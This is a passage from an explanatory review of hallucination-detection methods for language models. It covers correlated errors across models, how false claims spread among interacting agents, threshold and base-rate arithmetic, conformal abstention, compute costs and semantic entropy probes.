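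*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also found that letting a model revise its answer alone worked better than an unguided debate among its copies. A system for detecting fabrication should therefore collect each agent's answer separately and record any disagreements before the agents discuss them. Early disagreement about an author's name suggests that the name was invented, and a debate could remove that evidence by leading the agents to agree on one name.

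### How often models share mistakes

Models from different companies are trained in similar ways on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

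Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for those similarities. Some agreement above the random-guessing rate is expected, because exam writers make wrong options tempting, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to favour some of them. But the result still counts against treating different models' answers as independent evidence.

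More recent tests show that different models can make the same errors, which can limit the value of checking one against another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

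Strong models are much more accurate when they all agree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimous but marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. In each of the other four, the models all failed for the same reason, such as leaving out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

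The value of agreement depends on how often the models are right. If two models are each right with probability a, independently of each other, and their wrong answers match with probability s, the chance that a shared answer is right is

a² / [a² + (1 − a)² × s]

With s at 0.6, a shared answer is right about 96% of the time if a is 0.8, but only 23% of the time if a is 0.3. When a question is about a detail of a nonexistent entity, a is 0, so every shared detail is false and s determines only how often the models agree.

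### False claims among interacting agents

Agreement is even weaker evidence if the models have read each other's answers. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes how a false claim can be softened, corrected or amplified as it passes along a chain of agents. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answer 1,317 questions over five rounds. Between rounds, each agent read some of the other agents' answers.

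Jamshidi's amplification factor is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. The reproduction number, borrowed from epidemiology, is the sum of the probabilities that an agent adopts claims from each of the others, averaged over agents. If every agent hears from two others and adopts each one's claims with probability 0.4, the number is 0.8. False claims should keep spreading when the number is above 1.

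| Condition | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Two agents make matching false claims | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| One agent makes false claims | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| The checker wrongly accepts false claims | 1.45 | 1.21 |

Without interference, false claims became slightly less common over the rounds. Another table in the paper gives an amplification factor of 1.00 for this condition, which also means no growth. Errors grew when Jamshidi planted false claims, and most when the checker was faulty. Planted claims from two agents grew even though their reproduction number was below 1, so the two measures don't always agree.

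With interference, the amplification factor also depended on how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 when they formed a ring, 1.37 when each could read all the others, and 1.45 when a few hubs connected most of them. Checking claims against an outside source was the most effective single defence, cutting the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. Lowering trust in unreliable agents and removing the worst ones as well brought the rate down to 7.2%.

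These results depend partly on a rule in Jamshidi's simulation that makes an agent's answer more likely to reach another agent when it has higher confidence attached. The experiment therefore doesn't independently show that confident claims spread more easily. The planted claims were also deliberate attacks, but an agent that invents an author unprompted could have a similar effect, since the next agent would see a name to repeat where it might otherwise have abstained.

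### When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement between models is good evidence that a detail is real when the models answered separately and the detail would be hard to guess. Naser found that when at least three of ten models cited the same work, it matched a database entry 95.6% of the time. This was 5.8 times the comparison group's rate, which implies a baseline of about 16%. Three models are unlikely to invent the same combination of title and authors. But requiring three models to agree favours famous works and would reject a real paper that only one model cites.

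Invented references seem to vary between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) included 50 passages whose published versions cited a reference known to be fabricated. Models that made up a reference for one of these passages generally made up a different one from the published fabrication. The titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of identifiers matched. This compares the models with published fabrications, not with each other, but it suggests that the topic alone doesn't determine the invented title.

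Names in software are easier to guess. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looked at invented names in code that uses crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. Churilov's five models also had 104 invented package names in common, so an open question doesn't guarantee independent answers.

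The clearest warning comes from *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). One model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had made up, in subjects such as physics and law, and marked one option as correct. Another model then answered the questions in a fresh session. Across 13 models from four families, the answers matched the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before the question, the rate rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the paragraph.

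People who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. The marked option was often the longest, but that didn't fully explain the models' success. The models evidently tend to make similar guesses about what a made-up concept is like.

Much of this agreement depends on seeing the options. Zhou and colleagues also calculated, for four open models, which option was most probable as a free answer when the model saw only the question. For questions written without a paragraph, this was the marked option only about a third of the time. Asking for a detail without offering choices should therefore reduce agreement on fictions, though it won't remove it.

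The models could often recognize a fictional concept when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real one, but they were much less likely to choose an added option stating that the concept didn't exist. A second model should therefore get a separate question about whether the concept exists, as well as the question about the detail.

The chance that two models independently give the same invented detail is the sum, over all possible answers, of the product of the probabilities the two models give that answer. If both spread their guesses evenly over the same 50 authors, they match 2% of the time. If a name suggests "Polish footballer" so strongly that each model gives that answer 80% of the time, they match at least 64% of the time. Five such models would all give that answer about a third of the time, so adding models doesn't make this kind of agreement trustworthy.

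Asking about invented names can show whether a question has this problem. Before trusting several models that agree on an unfamiliar athlete's nationality and sport, a user could ask them the same question about a few made-up names of the same type. If the models also agree on those, their agreement about the athlete is weak evidence that they know who the athlete is. If they agree on the athlete's first club but abstain or give scattered answers when asked for the first clubs of the made-up names, that is much better evidence that they have learned something about a real person.

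## Thresholds, false alarms and cost

A detector produces a score, which a system usually turns into an action by using a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system gives the answer. If it is above, the system can add a warning, search for evidence or abstain, the three uses Farquhar and colleagues suggest. A system can also have several thresholds, for example warning at 0.4 and abstaining at 0.8.

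The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, then answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point and 90% if it loses nine. A search can show that a flagged answer was right, so it makes sense to search at a lower fabrication score than the one that triggers a refusal.

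However, agreement scores aren't probabilities. As Ding's audit showed, most samples can agree on a wrong answer, so a fixed cut-off, such as one half in *Do I Really Know?*, won't suit every model. Choosing a threshold therefore requires labelled examples of the kind of question users ask.

### Why rare fabrications make flags unreliable

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 20% of sound answers. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

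| Fabricated answers | Fabrications caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 320 | 120 | 73% | 14% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If b is the share of answers that are fabricated, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

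share of flags that are right = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

As models fabricate less often, the base rate b falls and most flags become false alarms. Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a bigger share of their errors in every sample, so the detection rate may fall too. If the detector caught only 40% of fabrications at a base rate of 5%, fewer than 10% of the details it flagged would be fabricated.

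When fabrications are rare, reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags more reliable than catching more fabrications does. Suppose 5% of answers contain fabrications. If a detector caught all of them but also flagged 20% of sound answers, only 21% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 80% of them and flagged 2% of sound answers, 68% would be correct.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. They built a set of sound and faulty references and asked models to judge each one without looking it up. The faulty references include invented papers and real papers with the wrong venue. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

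| Model | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that are right if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

At that base rate, 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Gemini's flags would be the most reliable, though it misses half of the faulty references. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training ended.

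GPT-5.1 with database access caught 97% of the faulty references but still flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. A fixed program that did the lookups first and passed only unresolved cases to a model caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged about 4% of the sound ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

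Another remedy is to check only where fabrication is likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against impersonation, recommends this for high-value decisions such as large transfers. A question-answering system could check only its answers to questions that mention unfamiliar names. If 30% of those answers are fabricated, 63% of the flags raised by the detector in the first table would be correct.

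### Accuracy on the remaining questions

Selective answering means refusing the most suspect questions and answering the rest. Farquhar and colleagues measure it with rejection accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the least suspect scores. The area under the curve of rejection accuracy against X (AURAC) summarises the result. A useless detector would leave accuracy unchanged at every X, so its AURAC would equal the model's ordinary accuracy. AURAC values for models of different ability therefore aren't directly comparable.

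Refusing every question flagged by the detector in the first table raises accuracy on the remaining questions but also withholds sound answers. If the model fabricates 40% of its answers, the system refuses 440 questions and accuracy on the other 560 rises from 60% to 86%, but it withholds 120 sound answers. If the model fabricates 5%, accuracy rises from 95% to 98.7%, but the system withholds 190 sound answers to stop 40 fabrications.

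### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention sets the threshold so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a chosen bound. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested it with a Gemini Pro model. The model answers once at temperature 0 and then ten more times at 0.9, and the system abstains if the number of samples that match the first answer is below the threshold.

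To set the threshold, the method needs n questions with known answers, called the calibration set. If W is the number of those questions that the system would answer wrongly at a given threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen bound. The extra 1 treats the next question as if the system were going to get it wrong. With 99 calibration questions and a bound of 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. With a bound of 5%, the method needs at least 19 questions, since even W = 0 fails the test with fewer. In the experiments, it abstained on everything when it had only 10 or 15.

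The guarantee is that the expected rate of wrong answers is at most α, and it holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score just leads to more abstentions. It has three main conditions:

- The calibration questions and the new ones must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. A threshold set on trivia questions guarantees nothing for users who ask about invented books.
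- The labels must be right. The researchers used automatic matching to decide whether answers were correct, and checked samples of its decisions by hand.
- The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. One unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

The bound also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. The table shows results on TriviaQA with 800 calibration questions. The results use a refined score, the expected number of matches according to the model's token probabilities.

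| Bound | Questions refused | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 20% |
| 20% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

The system met both bounds, but under the stricter one about 20% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with 16% under the looser one. With only 200 test questions, that difference could be chance, but refusing far more questions didn't make the remaining answers more accurate.

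With the simple count of matches, the system refused every question at the 10% bound. This implies that the model answered at least 80 of the 800 calibration questions incorrectly while rating all ten samples as matching. No threshold on agreement can remove these consistent errors.

On TriviaQA, the probability of the single temperature-0 answer worked about as well as resampling, with the system refusing 54% of questions at the 10% bound. Resampling was worth the extra computation on longer answers. On a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the system refused 33% of questions at a 5% bound using the refined score and 61% using the answer's probability.

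### Counting the calls

The table lists the number of language model calls for several checks. Each count includes the call that produces the answer, except for the reference check, which starts from an existing title.

| Check | Calls |
|---|---|
| One reference: ask for the authors three times, compare each pair of lists | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| One short answer: ten samples, one prompt that counts the matches | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
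| One short answer: ten samples, a separate comparison for each | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Biography with seven claims: semantic entropy for each claim | 1 + 1 + 7 × 20 = 142 |
| Biography with eight sentences: SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no prompt, 20 samples | 1 + 20 + 8 × 20 = 181 |
| Biography with seven claims: three cross-examinations of each claim | 1 + 1 + 7 × 36 = 254 |

The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues used averaged about seven claims each, and those that Manakul and colleagues used averaged about eight sentences. Farquhar and colleagues' method makes one call to split a biography into claims, then two calls per claim to write questions and 18 to answer them. A small entailment model then compares the answers, but the table doesn't count that step.

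The number of calls for cross-examination is only an example, because the examiner decides when to stop. It assumes one call to write five questions, five to answer them, one to write three follow-ups, three to answer those, one to confirm that no more are needed and one for the verdict. The total is 12 calls, or 36 for the three examinations in Cohen and colleagues' majority vote.

Calls also differ in price and speed. A yes-or-no check produces a short reply, but its prompt has to include a whole sampled biography. Samples can run at the same time, so twenty need not take much longer than one. A cross-examination has to run mostly in sequence, because follow-up questions depend on earlier answers.

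### Using fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce model calls is to draw fewer samples. Going from 20 samples to five cuts SelfCheckGPT's calls for a biography from 181 to 46, with little loss of accuracy in the tests described earlier. A better estimator can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

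A system can also draw extra samples only for the questions that seem to need them. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) uses signs of uncertainty in a single reasoning run to decide whether more runs are necessary. If such a check sent one question in five for ten more samples, the average would be three answers per question, compared with eleven if every question got the extra samples. The risk is that a confident fabrication passes the check and is never resampled.

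### Semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy probes replace the samples with a reading of the model's internal state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained them in four steps:

1. The model answers a question at temperature 0, and the researchers save its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer and token.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and a program computes the discrete semantic entropy.
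3. A cut-off divides the questions into high and low entropy.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict from the hidden state which group a question belongs to.

The sampling happens only during training. Afterwards the probe needs a single pass through the model and adds almost no computation. Training also needs no correct answers, so a developer could use any collection of questions.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did only slightly worse when they read the model's state before it started its answer, so a system could refuse a question without generating anything. In another test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained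 with such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well the entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness detected wrong answers. The two performed about equally well on question sets that were in the training data. On other question sets, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn patterns specific to one set of questions.

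Full sampling still did better than the probes. Some of the probes' highest scores, on biomedical questions, may come from detecting yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy. Because the probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, they probably also miss fabrications that the model repeats consistently.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so each sample takes more compute and the samples may agree more often. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that a model may consider and discard several answers within one run, so some of its uncertainty never appears as a difference between runs.

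They tested three open reasoning models on 17 question sets and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They compared agreement between samples, the model's stated confidence, and the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC.

| Subject | Confidence, 1 sample | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
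| Other science and technical subjects | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Combining agreement between two samples with the model's stated confidence detected fabricated details better than using either signal alone with eight samples, and took a quarter of the compute. In a separate comparison with one of the models, agreement was a much weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

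Most of these questions were multiple-choice, so samples could agree by chance. Agreement may be more informative when a model has to say who wrote an invented book, but Del and colleagues didn't test such questions.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models that process images and text overconfident, so the token probabilities of a single answer may be a poorer substitute for resampling when these models reason.

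### Access to commercial models

Resampling works with any commercial model whose answers vary. Other methods depend on what the provider exposes, and that can change. OpenAI, for example, began to provide token probabilities for GPT-4 after Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but before they published them. Semantic entropy probes need hidden states, so in practice they suit open models and companies that run their own models.

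When a provider returns token probabilities, a short list of alternatives for each token is enough. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that most of the benefit came from seeing two or three candidates per token instead of one.

Some services don't let users set the temperature, but the exact value may not matter much. *From Tokens to Semantics* tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally made it less common for all answers to mean the same thing, but didn't consistently improve detection. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) got its best results between about 0.3 and 0.7. Very low temperatures removed the variety the method needs, and very high ones added random variation.

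Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *HALLMARK* reports results collected in May and September 2026 and warns that such changes can affect comparisons between the two dates. They also break the assumption behind conformal abstention, because the calibration answers no longer come from the model in use. The developer then has to rerun the calibration questions and set a new threshold.
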